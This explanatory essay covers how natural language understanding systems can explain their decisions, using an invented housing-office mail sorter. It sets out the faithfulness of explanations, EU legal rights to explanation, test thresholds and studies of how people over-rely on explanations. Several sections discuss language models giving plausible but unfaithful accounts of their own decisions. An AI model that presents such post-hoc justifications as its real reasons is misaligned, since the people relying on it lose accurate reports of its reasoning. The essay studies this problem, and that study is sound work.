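# Explaining the decisions of natural language understanding systems: what is required, and whether the systems can do it themselves

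## What it means for a language system to explain a decision

Natural language understanding is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out what people mean by what they write or say. Its systems sort letters, answer questions about contracts, screen posts for abuse and pick the urgent cases out of an inbox. Many of those outputs are decisions about people, and the person affected, or the official responsible for the result, may ask why the system decided as it did. That question is hard to answer because the systems are now mostly large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and contain no written rules for the task.

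Take an invented case. On 3 January a tenant writes to the housing office that acts as landlord: "The heating man came, but he didn't fix it. The baby is cold." The office runs incoming mail through a language model, and the model marks this message urgent. Most people would agree with the label. A full explanation of it would have to name at least these things:

- "It" is the heating, and "didn't" negates the repair, so the heating is still broken. This much comes from the linguistic context, meaning what the words and their structure contribute: grammar, negation, what a pronoun refers to, earlier sentences.
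- A tenant is writing to a landlord, in January. That is the situational context: who is speaking to whom, when, where and for what purpose. For a deployed system it includes the office's instructions and whatever user details the office supplies. It turns two flat statements into a request for help, although the tenant never asks for anything.
- Cold harms infants. The tenant doesn't write this anywhere. It belongs to world knowledge, the facts and common sense that a decision needs and the text does not state.

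The three overlap. The word "heating" appears only inside "heating man", so grammar alone does not settle what "it" refers to; the reader also has to know what a heating man does. January implies cold weather in Oslo but not in Melbourne, where it is summer. The tenant never connects the two sentences, so the reader has to infer the "because". Still, the division helps check explanations that only point at words. "Urgent, because of 'baby' and 'cold'" would fit a message that is not urgent, such as "The baby is over her cold, thank you", just as well.

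### Where the goal of deep understanding comes from

Deep natural language understanding combines a text with its situation and with unstated knowledge. It has been a stated goal of European language technology research since about 2017, originally as part of a campaign about the poor state of software for most European languages.

The campaign's founding document is a 2017 study for the European Parliament's Science and Technology Options Assessment committee (STOA), *Language equality in the digital age*, by Rivera Pastor, Tarín Quirós and colleagues. It treats language barriers as the problem and lists a fragmented market and uncoordinated funding among the obstacles for European researchers and firms who might remove them. STOA (2017) conceded when introducing the study to the public that existing systems were "far from achieving human abilities". The study recommended a large research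 programme, the Human Language Project. According to Rehm and Hegele's *Language Technology for Multilingual Europe*, the project's key scientific goal is deep natural language understanding, including language generation, by 2030. Rehm and Hegele surveyed 634 people, mostly from universities and research centres, in the early summer of 2017. Of the respondents, 87% called the goal realistic, although about a quarter thought the work would take more than fifteen years, and so continue past 2030. Since 97% also wanted the programme to exist, the 87% probably reflects the field's enthusiasm at least as much as its forecast.

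Parliament followed with a resolution on 11 September 2018, by 592 votes to 45 with 4 abstentions. *The European Language Technology Landscape in 2020* (Rehm, Marheinecke and colleagues, 2020) reports that the resolution suggests intensifying research and funding for deep natural language understanding. The phrase also appears in Parltrack's *9 Amendments of Zdzisław KRASNODĘBSKI related to 2018/2028(INI)*, in a paragraph of a committee's draft opinion that favours a funding scheme with that aim. The European Parliament's official summary of the resolution, *Language equality in the digital age*, covers threatened languages, a Commissioner's portfolio and a funding programme, but mentions neither deep understanding nor explanation.

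The goal became prominent in the European Language Equality agenda, which researchers and industry drew up in response to the resolution. Rehm and Way's *Strategic Research, Innovation and Implementation Agenda for Digital Language Equality in Europe* sets two aims for 2030: equality between languages in digital technology and deep natural language understanding. It describes the second as hard for computers because meaning depends on linguistic and situational context, people leave out whatever they presume their community already shares, and readers have to infer important parts of the meaning. All three are true of the two-sentence heating message. *Natural Language Understanding and Interaction in Advanced Language Technologies*, a 2023 call for proposals in CORDIS, the EU's research database, has a similar aim. It invites work on context-aware models that combine factual knowledge with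 information about situation and time, but explanation is not among its requirements.

These documents require systems to explain themselves less than one might hope. Rehm and Way recommend "making interpretability and explainability of AI models a priority", but only in one clause of one item on a long list of research recommendations. Their indicative budget for the EU's share, 840 million euros, has lines for language modelling, data, translation, text understanding, speech and infrastructure, but none for explanation.

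The most explicit statement is in the companion chapter on text analytics, *Deep Dive Text Analytics and Natural Language Understanding* (Gómez-Pérez, García-Silva and colleagues, 2023). It describes neural language models as black boxes and calls their lack of explanatory capability "a major obstacle" to using them where regulation demands systems that can justify every decision. It later asks for a next generation of tools that "offer explanations", but does not specify what an explanation has to contain or who has to be able to follow it. The chapter also argues that every text-analytics product needs a requirement statement that somebody can check it against, but its worked example is a program that detects certain types of names in Spanish and Portuguese. None of these documents includes such a statement for explanations.

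### How a language model arrives at "urgent"

Gómez-Pérez and colleagues had in mind models such as BERT and GPT-3, which are now old. But most current language models are also transformers, and a rough picture of how a transformer computes is enough to see why its decisions are hard to explain.

The model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Heating" may be one token and "didn't" two or three. The office's instructions, the date and the tenant's details are in the same sequence as the message, so the model receives the situational context only as text. If the office leaves out the date, the model can't take into account that it is January.

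The model then turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands of them. It has a stack of layers, typically several dozen, and at each layer it computes a new list for every token from the lists one layer below. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. While the model processes the message, it can hold an interim result such as "the heating is still broken" only in its activations.

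Information moves between tokens through attention. For each token *i*, the model computes a weight for itself and for every earlier token *j*:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here *q* and *k* are lists of *d* numbers that the model derives from the activations of the two tokens. The weights for one token add up to 1, and the model uses them to mix information from the earlier tokens into the current one. If the weight from "it" to "heating" is large, information about the heating can pass into the activation at "it". A layer does this many times in parallel with different *q* and *k*, then transforms each token's activation separately.

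The multipliers in these calculations are all parameters of the model, and large models have billions of them. Training sets the parameters, mostly by repeatedly adjusting them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token of existing text. They stay fixed while the model reads the tenant's message. If the fact that cold harms infants plays any part in the decision, and the office's instructions don't mention it, it has to come from the parameters. Knowledge held in the parameters is stored knowledge, as opposed to text supplied with the question.

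From the activation at the last position the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{\exp(z_t)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that "urgent" scores 4.0, "routine" scores 2.0 and everything else is negligible. The odds are then exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, and "urgent" has a probability of 0.88. Some systems always take the top token, but others draw one at random according to these probabilities and would mark the same message routine about 12 times in 100. In those runs, chance is part of the reason the system chose "routine".

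The program appends the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the whole calculation for the next one. A model writes all its text this way, including explanations. Many current models write a step-by-step reasoning trace before they answer, and the tokens of that trace serve as input to the decision. If the office instead asks "why?" after the label has appeared, the model computes its reply from the message, the word "urgent" and the new question. Attention can still draw on the activations at the earlier tokens, so the reply could in principle reflect the computation that took place there. The procedure doesn't ensure that it does, and the model could equally produce a reply that fits the message and the label regardless of how the label was produced.

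### Why no list of rules exists to read off

Rule-based systems were the norm in the text-analytics industry, as Gómez-Pérez and colleagues recount, until machine learning began to combine with them or replace them. A rule-based mail sorter for the housing office might have a rule that marks a message urgent if it contains a word for heating, a word for failure and a word for a small child, and the month is between November and March. When that rule fires, it is the explanation for the decision, and some early programs could print the rules they had used.

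A language model has no line that states a rule such as "infants are vulnerable". Each of its parameters is a multiplier used in processing messages on many different subjects. An engineer with full access could write down every multiplication that led the model to label a message "urgent". This record would be a complete and exact account of the cause, but it would contain billions of operations and no term for a baby or for January. Somebody has to compress it into a few statements in human terms, and there are many ways to do so, some of which leave out what mattered to the decision. This difficulty exists even with full access to the model, though a vendor's secrecy can add to it.

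The numbers may still have a readable structure. A model may well treat messages about infants in a regular way, and researchers can look for such regularities by experiment. But they have to discover them and then show that they have described them correctly, which nobody had to do with the mail sorter's rule.

### What "why?" can ask

Three people might ask why the message came out urgent, and want different things.

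The engineer who maintains the system wants to know which features of the input and which steps inside the model caused the label. The officer who has to defend the order of the repair queue wants a justification, meaning the facts and policies that make "urgent" the right label. If the office has a rule that homes with infants and no heating get a visit the same day, that rule and the facts of the case are enough, and the officer could write the justification without having seen the software. A neighbour whose own heating complaint was labelled routine wants to know what would have changed the result, such as whether the tenant's message would also have been labelled routine without its last sentence.

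A correct answer to one of these questions can leave the others open. A sorter that marks every message containing the word "baby" as urgent gets the tenant's message right, and the officer's justification stands, but the cause is a crude word match that will also send an engineer to "The baby loves the new radiators". Answering the neighbour's question doesn't settle the engineer's either. Suppose, for illustration, that the unrepaired heating and the cold baby each add 1.0 to the gap between the two scores. Removing "The baby is cold" shrinks the gap from 2.0 to 1.0 and lowers the probability of "urgent" from 0.88 to 0.73, so a system that takes the top token would still print "urgent". Someone who looked only at the label would conclude that the removed sentence had nothing to do with the decision, even though it accounted for half the gap.

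The demand in the text-analytics chapter combines two of these questions. Gómez-Pérez and colleagues say that the models are hard to interpret, which is about causes, but the regulation they have in mind requires decisions to be justified. A housing office could meet a demand for justification alone by having a clerk, or a second program, write a sound paragraph based on the office's policy under every label. Each label would be defensible, but nobody would have learned what the model responds to. The engineer's complete causal record would show that, but not whether any label was right. Legal duties differ in which of the two they require, so anyone who demands "an explanation" has to say which one they mean.

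### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers who judge explanations of a decision's cause distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the decision. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose the office asks its model for a reason and gets this: "The home has no heating in January and there is an infant in it. Infants lose heat quickly, so the repair cannot wait." The explanation covers the words, the situation and the unstated fact about babies, and a careful housing officer might have written it. Now suppose the office had tuned the model on its old mail, in which staff had escalated nearly every message about a failed repair visit because complaints about contractors went straight to a manager. Suppose also that the model learned this pattern, and that "came, but didn't fix"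 produced the label while the mention of the baby had no effect. The explanation's factual statements would still be true and it would justify the label well, but it would be false as an account of what caused the label.

The difference shows in the next message, "Our heating has been off since Sunday and the baby is cold." It mentions no repair visit, and the model marks it routine. An officer who had believed the explanation would have been sure that the model could not mark this message routine.

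The faithful account would have been something like "messages that report a failed visit get marked urgent". Most readers would find that odd, and some would blame the explanation when the fault is in the sorter. Asking people whether an explanation satisfies them is a poor test of faithfulness, because people who see only the message, the label and the two accounts have good reason to prefer the false one.

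Real cases are likely to be less clear-cut. The failed visit might contribute most to the "urgent" decision and the baby only a little. An explanation that mentions only the baby would then name a real cause but omit the main one. Faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree, and judging it requires knowing which factors contributed and roughly how much.

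## Writing down what an explanation must contain

Almost any fluent paragraph would satisfy a contract requirement that "the system shall explain its decisions." A housing office that wants a stricter requirement has to specify who will receive the explanation, which decision it covers, which alternative it compares that decision with, and what evidence will show that the requirement has been met. It helps to settle these in order, since each answer narrows the options for the next.

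### Recipient, decision, contrast, evidence

Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025), in *How should an explanation be?*, illustrate the choice of recipient with a loan. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, while a data scientist debugging the same model needs a different explanation. The housing office has at least four kinds of recipient. The affected person (the tenant, or the neighbour whose complaint was labelled routine) needs to see which facts the system used, to correct any that are wrong. The operator, the officer working through the queue, has perhaps a minute per message and needs to know whether to overrule the label. An auditor looks at thousands of labels at once and wants explanations in a uniform format, to search for patterns such as messages in poor English being labelled routine. The developer wants causes in enough detail to repair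 the sorter. No single text will suit all four, but the office can write a separate explanation for each from one record of the factors that mattered, which at least stops the explanations from contradicting each other.

The requirement should also state which outcome is to be explained. The model outputs a label, but the tenant cares whether an engineer comes today, which may also depend on a clerk, a rota and a budget. Even a perfect explanation of the label won't explain why nobody came. The requirement should also specify the version of the model, the office's instructions, the date and tenant details sent with the message, and whether the system draws its label at random, because a change in any of these can change the label. Finally, it should specify whether the explanation concerns one message or the sorter in general, which Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues call local and global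 explanations respectively. The two need to be distinguished because a statement such as "The system gives priority to homes with infants" may be true of the sorter on average but false of this message.

Then there is the contrast. Suppose the office uses three labels: emergency, urgent and routine. "Why urgent rather than routine?" calls for the broken heating and the baby. "Why urgent rather than emergency?" has another answer, perhaps that nobody mentions a smell of gas and the baby isn't ill. In terms of the model's scores, the question about urgent and routine concerns only the gap between two of them:

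$$z_{\text{urgent}} - z_{\text{routine}}$$

Anything that raises both scores by the same amount cancels out. Suppose both scores rise by 3.0 because the message reports a fault. That does not belong in the answer, even if it is the largest single influence on the scores.

The office should write down the evidence it will accept before it sees any explanations, or it will be tempted to accept whatever reads well. For the neighbour, the finished requirement might look like this, with illustrative numbers throughout:

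> The tenant can get an explanation of at most 120 words, within two working days, for any message that the sorter labels routine. The explanation names the facts that led to "routine" rather than "urgent", and at least one change in those facts that would have led to "urgent". Every quarter, staff who did not build the sorter test these explanations on 200 messages.

### What European law asks for

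Two provisions of EU law give people something like a right to an explanation. The older is Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. It was unclear exactly what that phrase required until the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

In that case a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score. According to the Austrian court, this score showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment the operator had relied on. A court-appointed expert thought CK should get her input data,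 the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would suffice, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency did not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm, but complexity did not excuse it from giving an explanation. The Austrian court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which answers a contrastive question.

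The important words for a language system are "actually applied". If a clerk wrote a sound paragraph under every label, that would satisfy a demand for justification alone, but it would not satisfy the Court's reading. The Court required the agency to explain the profiling that actually took place, including why its result differed from the one CK had received. This comes close to a legal demand for faithfulness at the level of personal data and criteria. However, the Court did not say how to establish that an account is true, and it did not adopt the expert's list. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

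The ruling concerns decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It does not apply to the housing office if an officer reads each message and makes up her own mind. It may apply if she passes on whatever label appears, since the same court held in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023) that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The neighbour would also have to show a significant effect, and a week without heating in January might well count as one.

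The newer provision, *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, entitles a person to obtain from the deployer (the organisation using the system) "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. It must also have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, one that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. So the neighbour might have a claim, but the tenant whose message the system marked urgent would not.

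As the University of Turku's *Right to Understand and Access to Justice* points out, Article 86 also applies where the system only supports a human decision, so involving an officer would not remove the duty. However, the duty may not apply because of the list in Annex III. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential public assistance, but sorting repair requests does not obviously fit that description, and the housing office could fall outside both provisions.

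Neither provision requires an account of the model's internal computation, requires the system to write the explanation itself, or sets a measure of how closely an explanation must match the system's behaviour. The University of Turku post concludes that both provisions leave providers and deployers considerable discretion over detail. It adds that the likely results are high-level descriptions, which are clear but rarely help anyone challenge a decision, or technical ones, which can help but usually take an expert to interpret.

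### When Article 86 applies

The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. Days earlier, the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which entered into force on 27 July. Many summaries reduce the Omnibus to "high-risk rules postponed", which leaves it unclear how the amendment affects Article 86.

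For Annex III systems, the amending text postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The list of amendments skips from Article 77 to Article 95, leaving Article 86 unchanged, and the amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, gives it no date of its own. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also shows the general date unchanged for everything without a specific one. Going by the wording, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

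The right to an explanation under Article 86 probably has little effect yet. It covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but the rule that classifies them as high-risk, Article 6(2), is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not apply until December 2027. A claimant could argue that Article 86 refers to the annex only for its list of systems, which already exists. The amending regulation does not address this, so a court may have to decide. There is also a practical problem. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, the organisation using the system is supposed to build its explanation from the provider's instructions for use under Article 13, and Article 13 is also postponed.

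Operators of systems on the market before the high-risk rules start have even longer, because the Act applies to them only once the system's design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A municipal landlord that bought its sorter in 2026 and did not change its design might not have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86 until that date, even if repair triage falls within Annex III.

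### What the standards add

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a voluntary scheme, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), which separates requirements that the legal texts run together:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. This sets no standard of quality, and a false reason satisfies it.
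- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process. This is separate from whether the output was right.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it is sufficiently confident of its output.

The sorter that reacts to failed visits but gives the cold baby as the reason for its label passes the first two principles and fails the third. The fourth would apply if the office forgot to supply the date, or if a message arrived in a language the sorter had not been tested on. The principles have no pass marks, so a buyer who writes "must comply with NIST's four principles" has not specified a test.

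The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define explainability in their terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989:2022, as the property of expressing the important factors behind a system's results in a way that people can understand. A note to the definition distinguishes this from arguing that the system took the best course, so under the standard an explanation gives causes rather than a justification. A more detailed document, ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, matches explanation methods to the aims of different groups over a system's life. It guides the choice of method, but an office could follow it conscientiously and still produce false explanations.

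### An acceptance table for the heating message

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues come closer to testable requirements by collecting five technical properties from the research literature and saying how to measure each. Complexity can be measured, for instance, by the number of conditions in an explanatory rule. Fidelity is the share of cases in which predictions made from the explanation match the model's own outputs, and accuracy is the share in which they match the correct labels. Robustness is how similar the explanations are for similar cases, and homogeneity is how consistent fidelity is across groups of people. They were writing about explanations added to ordinary machine-learning models and put large general-purpose models outside their scope, though they assume the basic principles carry over.

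The table below adapts these ideas to the housing office's sorter. Every threshold in it is illustrative.

| Property | Test | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | People who have read the explanation predict the sorter's label for edited versions of the message, half of which get a different label | 85% of predictions match the sorter, and readers beat people who saw no explanation by 15 points |
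| Coverage of all three kinds of context | Testers change one linguistic factor (the negation), one situational factor (the month) and one that depends on world knowledge (a baby becomes an adult) | In 95% of messages, the explanation names every factor that moves the probability of "urgent" by 0.10 or more, and states for each kind of context if there was none |
| Minimality | Testers take each stated reason out of the message in turn | At most four reasons, of which no more than one in ten moves the probability by less than 0.02 |
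| Stability across rewordings | Testers write ten versions with the same facts in other words and compare the stated reasons | Average overlap of 0.8 wherever the label and its probability stay about the same |
| Admission of uncertainty | Testers delete a fact the decision needs, such as the date, or choose messages near the borderline | The explanation mentions the gap or the close call in 95% of these cases, and raises a false alarm in at most 10% of clear ones |
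| Intelligibility | Tenants read the explanation once and then name a change that would have altered the label | 80% answer correctly without help |

The comparison with people who saw no explanation is necessary because testers can predict many labels by common sense alone. Anyone can guess that "the heating works again" will change the label from "urgent" to "routine". If testers get 80% right without an explanation and 85% right with one, they have learned very little about the sorter from the explanation. The mix of edits matters for a similar reason. If 85% of the edits did not change the label, a tester could reach the threshold by answering "no change" every time.

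Coverage can conflict with faithfulness. If an office requires every explanation to cover words, situation and world knowledge, it will get all three, even from a sorter that ignores the month. "The date made no difference" is therefore an acceptable answer for the coverage row. The office may not welcome that answer, but it needs to know before next winter that the sorter ignores the date.

The overlap in the stability row is the number of reasons that two explanations share, divided by the number of different reasons they contain between them:

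$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the explanation of the original message names the broken heating, the infant and January, and the explanation of a reworded version names the broken heating, the infant and the failed visit. They share two of four reasons, so the overlap is 0.5 and the pair falls well short. But an explanation should change if the sorter responded to different things in the two versions, and in that case the instability is in the sorter. Restricting the test to rewordings with the same label and a similar probability removes some of these cases. When the score is low, someone should check the decision as well as the explanation.

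A threshold also means little without a sample size. If the true rate is *p* and the office tests *n* independent cases, about 95% of measured rates will fall within

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a true rate of 85%, the margin of error is plus or minus 5 points for 200 cases and nearly 16 points for 20. With only 20 cases, the office could hardly tell a good explanation from a mediocre one. Two hundred edits of a single message don't count as 200 independent cases, because the sorter may treat that message differently from others.

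Explanations can also pass overall while failing for one group. If they are 95% faithful for nine in ten messages and 45% faithful for the rest, they are 90% faithful overall and the office passes its own test. The rest might be messages from people writing in their second language. The homogeneity property addresses this problem, and the simplest way to include it is to require the thresholds to hold separately for each group the office can identify.

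The faithfulness test scores predictions against the sorter's label, but it is easy to score them against the correct label by mistake. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues distinguish accuracy, which is agreement with the correct label, from fidelity, which is agreement with the model's label. They also hold that a post-hoc explanation (one added to a finished model) is always less accurate than the model it explains, which seems too strong. For the sorter that reacts to failed visits, the false explanation about cold babies would match the officers' judgement more often than the sorter does. High accuracy with low fidelity suggests that the explanation describes how a sensible officer would decide rather than how the sorter does.

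### What explanations do to the people who read them

Even if the results in all six rows are good, the officers could still make worse decisions, because none of the rows tests what people do with an explanation when the label is wrong.

Earlier studies had found that explanations improved the decisions of people working with an AI system, but in those studies the system alone was more accurate than both the people and the team, so anything that made people defer more would raise the score. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing systems about as accurate as their participants, so that blind deference would not improve accuracy. Participants judged the sentiment of beer reviews and book reviews and answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the system's recommendation with a confidence figure, and others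 saw an explanation as well. Teams outperformed both the person and the system alone, but explanations brought no further improvement. They made participants more likely to accept the recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

Studies with large language models have since found much the same. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a model's responses. The researchers varied whether a response was correct, cited sources, and came with an explanation, and whether that explanation contradicted itself. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect responses. Participants relied less on incorrect responses when sources were provided or the explanation was inconsistent. In *What large language models know and what people think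 they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's default explanations, and that longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy, which gives some support for keeping the row on uncertainty.

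A contrast may help too, if the explanation presents both sides. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims. Those who read a model's explanations were about as accurate as those who read search results, and faster, but they followed the model too readily when it was wrong. Showing a case for the claim and a case against it reduced this overreliance, but did not make people significantly more accurate than search results alone did.

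These experiments show that readers cannot reliably recognise a wrong answer when given a fluent argument for it, and a self-explanation by the sorter (an account written by the model that made the decision) would reach the officer as such an argument. They don't show that a faithful explanation would mislead people, because most of the explanations were arguments for an answer, and nobody had first established that they described what produced it. The participants also had less at stake than an officer with a cold infant in the queue.

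The office can test for this by adding messages it knows are wrongly labelled to the officers' queue. Suppose 20 labels in a batch of 100 are wrong. Without explanations, the officers catch 12 of the 20 and accept 68 of the 80 correct ones, which makes 80 right decisions. With explanations, they catch only 8 but accept 76, which makes 84. They make more right decisions overall but miss wrong labels for four more households. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the wrong labels were, so the requirement should set a minimum for wrong labels caught and have them reported separately from correct labels accepted.

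### Testing reliability instead

If explanations are hard to verify and can make people less critical, one could stop requiring them and just test whether the sorter's labels are correct. Two philosophers have made versions of this argument.

Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that when causal knowledge is uncertain, the ability to explain a result can matter less than the ability to produce it and verify its accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they use lithium for mood disorders without a settled account of its mechanism. They rely on trials instead. Many convincing causal explanations in medicine have also turned out to be wrong and harmed patients. London wants systems to be carefully validated for a defined use and used only for that purpose.

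In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan questions the demand for interpretability. She argues that terms such as "interpretable" have no agreed meaning, and that people want interpretability mostly for the sake of something else, such as justified trust or freedom from discrimination. They can often pursue those aims directly. A record of reliable performance can justify relying on a system, and an audit of its data and outcomes can reveal discrimination even if nobody understands its parameters.

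This seems right for the office choosing between two sorters, which should look at error rates first. A sorter that explains itself well but misses one in ten messages about a cold baby is the worse choice. But the neighbour who received a decision wants to know whether his was a mistake. If the sorter handles 1,000 messages a month and is right 95% of the time (again, illustrative numbers), it makes 50 mistakes. He can't learn from the accuracy rate whether his message is among them, but he might from an explanation, if it shows that the system had taken his flat for an empty one. The Court of Justice made a similar point in the Dun & Bradstreet case when it said that people who don't understand the reasons for an automated decision cannot properly exercise their right to contest it. In CK's case, even an excellent accuracy record for the agency would not have revealed that the score it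 sent her contradicted the one behind the refusal.

A defender of London or Krishnan could respond that the neighbour needs a competent person to review the decision, with or without an explanation. A review would often be quicker, and the GDPR already gives people a right to human intervention in many automated decisions. But without an explanation, he has to guess whether an appeal is worth making and which fact to correct, and the reviewing officer may simply defer to the label.

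Measuring reliability also requires a standard to compare against. Researchers in a drug trial can count the patients who recover, but nobody observes a message's "true" urgency. The office would probably score the sorter against its own old mail, and a sorter that had learned from that mail to react to failed visits would score very well. Validating the sorter for a defined use, as London insists, would reveal this problem only if somebody thought to include messages that mention a cold baby but no failed visit. The testers would have known to include them if they had seen a faithful explanation of a few "urgent" labels.

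## Asking the system for its reasons

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the sorter. An officer can type "Why is this urgent?" under the label and get a fluent paragraph within seconds. The value of this explanation depends partly on when she asks, in what form, and what text the model has available.

### When to ask, and in what form

The model can give its reasons before the label or after it. Write *x* for the message with its instructions and details, *y* for the label and *z* for the explanation. If the label comes first, the probability of a particular label and explanation is

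$$p(y \mid x)\; p(z \mid x, y)$$

and if the explanation comes first, it is

$$p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

An explanation can influence the label only if the model generates the explanation first, and even then it may have no effect.

However, asking for reasons before the label can change the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) cites studies in which asking models for explanations made their answers less accurate. Suppose the office normally has the sorter print only a label, and asks for reasons before the label only when someone complains. The office then gets reasons for a new decision, made from a different prompt, and sometimes the new label will differ from the one the person complained about.

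Free text is the easiest form to read, but it gives the model the most room for plausible filler. Highlighted words are more compact, but they can only show what is in the input. The sorter could highlight "baby" and "cold", but not the fact that cold harms infants, because the message doesn't state it. If the model instead marks each factor on a list as relevant or irrelevant, its explanation has to cover factors it would not otherwise have mentioned, such as the tenant's tone. However, the office has to think of those factors first, and the list may influence the answer.

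The officer can also ask for a counterfactual edit, the smallest change that would have turned "urgent" into "routine". This answers the neighbour's question, and anyone with access to the sorter can check the answer by running the edited message. Mayne and colleagues (2025), cited in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), found that models tend to change either far more than necessary or too little to alter the result.

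Lastly, the officer can ask in the same conversation or a fresh one. If the text is exactly the same, the model has essentially the same activations to draw on either way, because activations depend only on the text and the fixed parameters. But if she pastes the tenant's message into a fresh conversation without its January date, the model will explain a different message from the one it labeled. The text can also change within a single conversation, if the program deletes the reasoning trace before the follow-up question. A fresh conversation also lets the officer attach the wrong label and see whether the model produces a justification for that too.

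### Why a reason given afterwards is a second prediction

In the heating example, the model gave "urgent" a probability of 0.88, and the program appended that label to the text. The officer's question follows the label, and the model predicts a reply word by word.

Each of those words is a prediction of what should follow a message like this one, the label "urgent" and the question "why?". People have written many sentences about cold babies and broken heating, so a model can produce a good one from the message and the label alone. The program never compares the reply with the calculation that led to 0.88.

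Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, write the two steps as separate functions:

$$Y = f(X, U_Y), \qquad Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)$$

*X* is the prompt, *Y* the decision and *Z* the explanation. The *U* terms represent everything else that affects each step, such as tendencies from the training data and randomness in choosing tokens. The explanation takes the decision as an input, but it need not include the factors in *U* that led to that decision. In the paper's example, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and answers that Jordan wanted to help. If adding the word "secretly" changed the answer to "to take credit", a faithful explanation would mention the secrecy. An explanation that described Jordan as generous would not match the new answer.

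Random choice makes the gap easier to see. Suppose the sorter draws its label at random according to the probabilities, and the draw comes out "routine". If someone asks why, it will probably give reasons for "routine", perhaps that an engineer has already attended, and not mention the draw. The activations before the label can't contain the outcome, because the draw had not happened yet.

Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and claim that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. The mechanism alone doesn't support such a strong claim, because attention lets a reply draw on earlier activations. Experiments on models' internal states are needed to test whether models use those activations to report their reasons. Without such evidence, a reason the system gives after the fact is only a guess about its own decision.

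### Learning to explain from people

Researchers were training systems to write their own reasons before today's chatbots existed. A large early collection for this purpose is *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018). It adds explanations to a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs in which the first sentence either implies the second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man in an orange vest leaning over a pickup truck, and the second describes a man touching a truck. The label is "entailment", and the explanation is that leaning over the truck implies touching it.

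More than 6,000 crowdworkers wrote the explanations. They saw each pair with its correct label, highlighted the words they thought essential, and then wrote a sentence using at least half of those words, with others added to connect them. Because the workers were justifying a label they had been given, a model trained on their sentences learns how people argue for a given answer. That is a different skill from reporting how the model reached its own answer.

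Camburu and colleagues tested networks that gave the label before the explanation and networks that gave it after. A network that predicted the label first got 83.96% of the labels right, about the same as one that gave no explanations. The researchers read its explanations for the first 100 test pairs and, where the label was correct, judged about 35% of the explanations correct. They also built a network that wrote the explanation first, and a second network that predicted the label from that explanation alone. In the better version of this system, label accuracy fell to 81.71%, but 64% of the explanations were correct. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if it was a sound argument for the label, so the 35% and 64% figures don't measure faithfulness.

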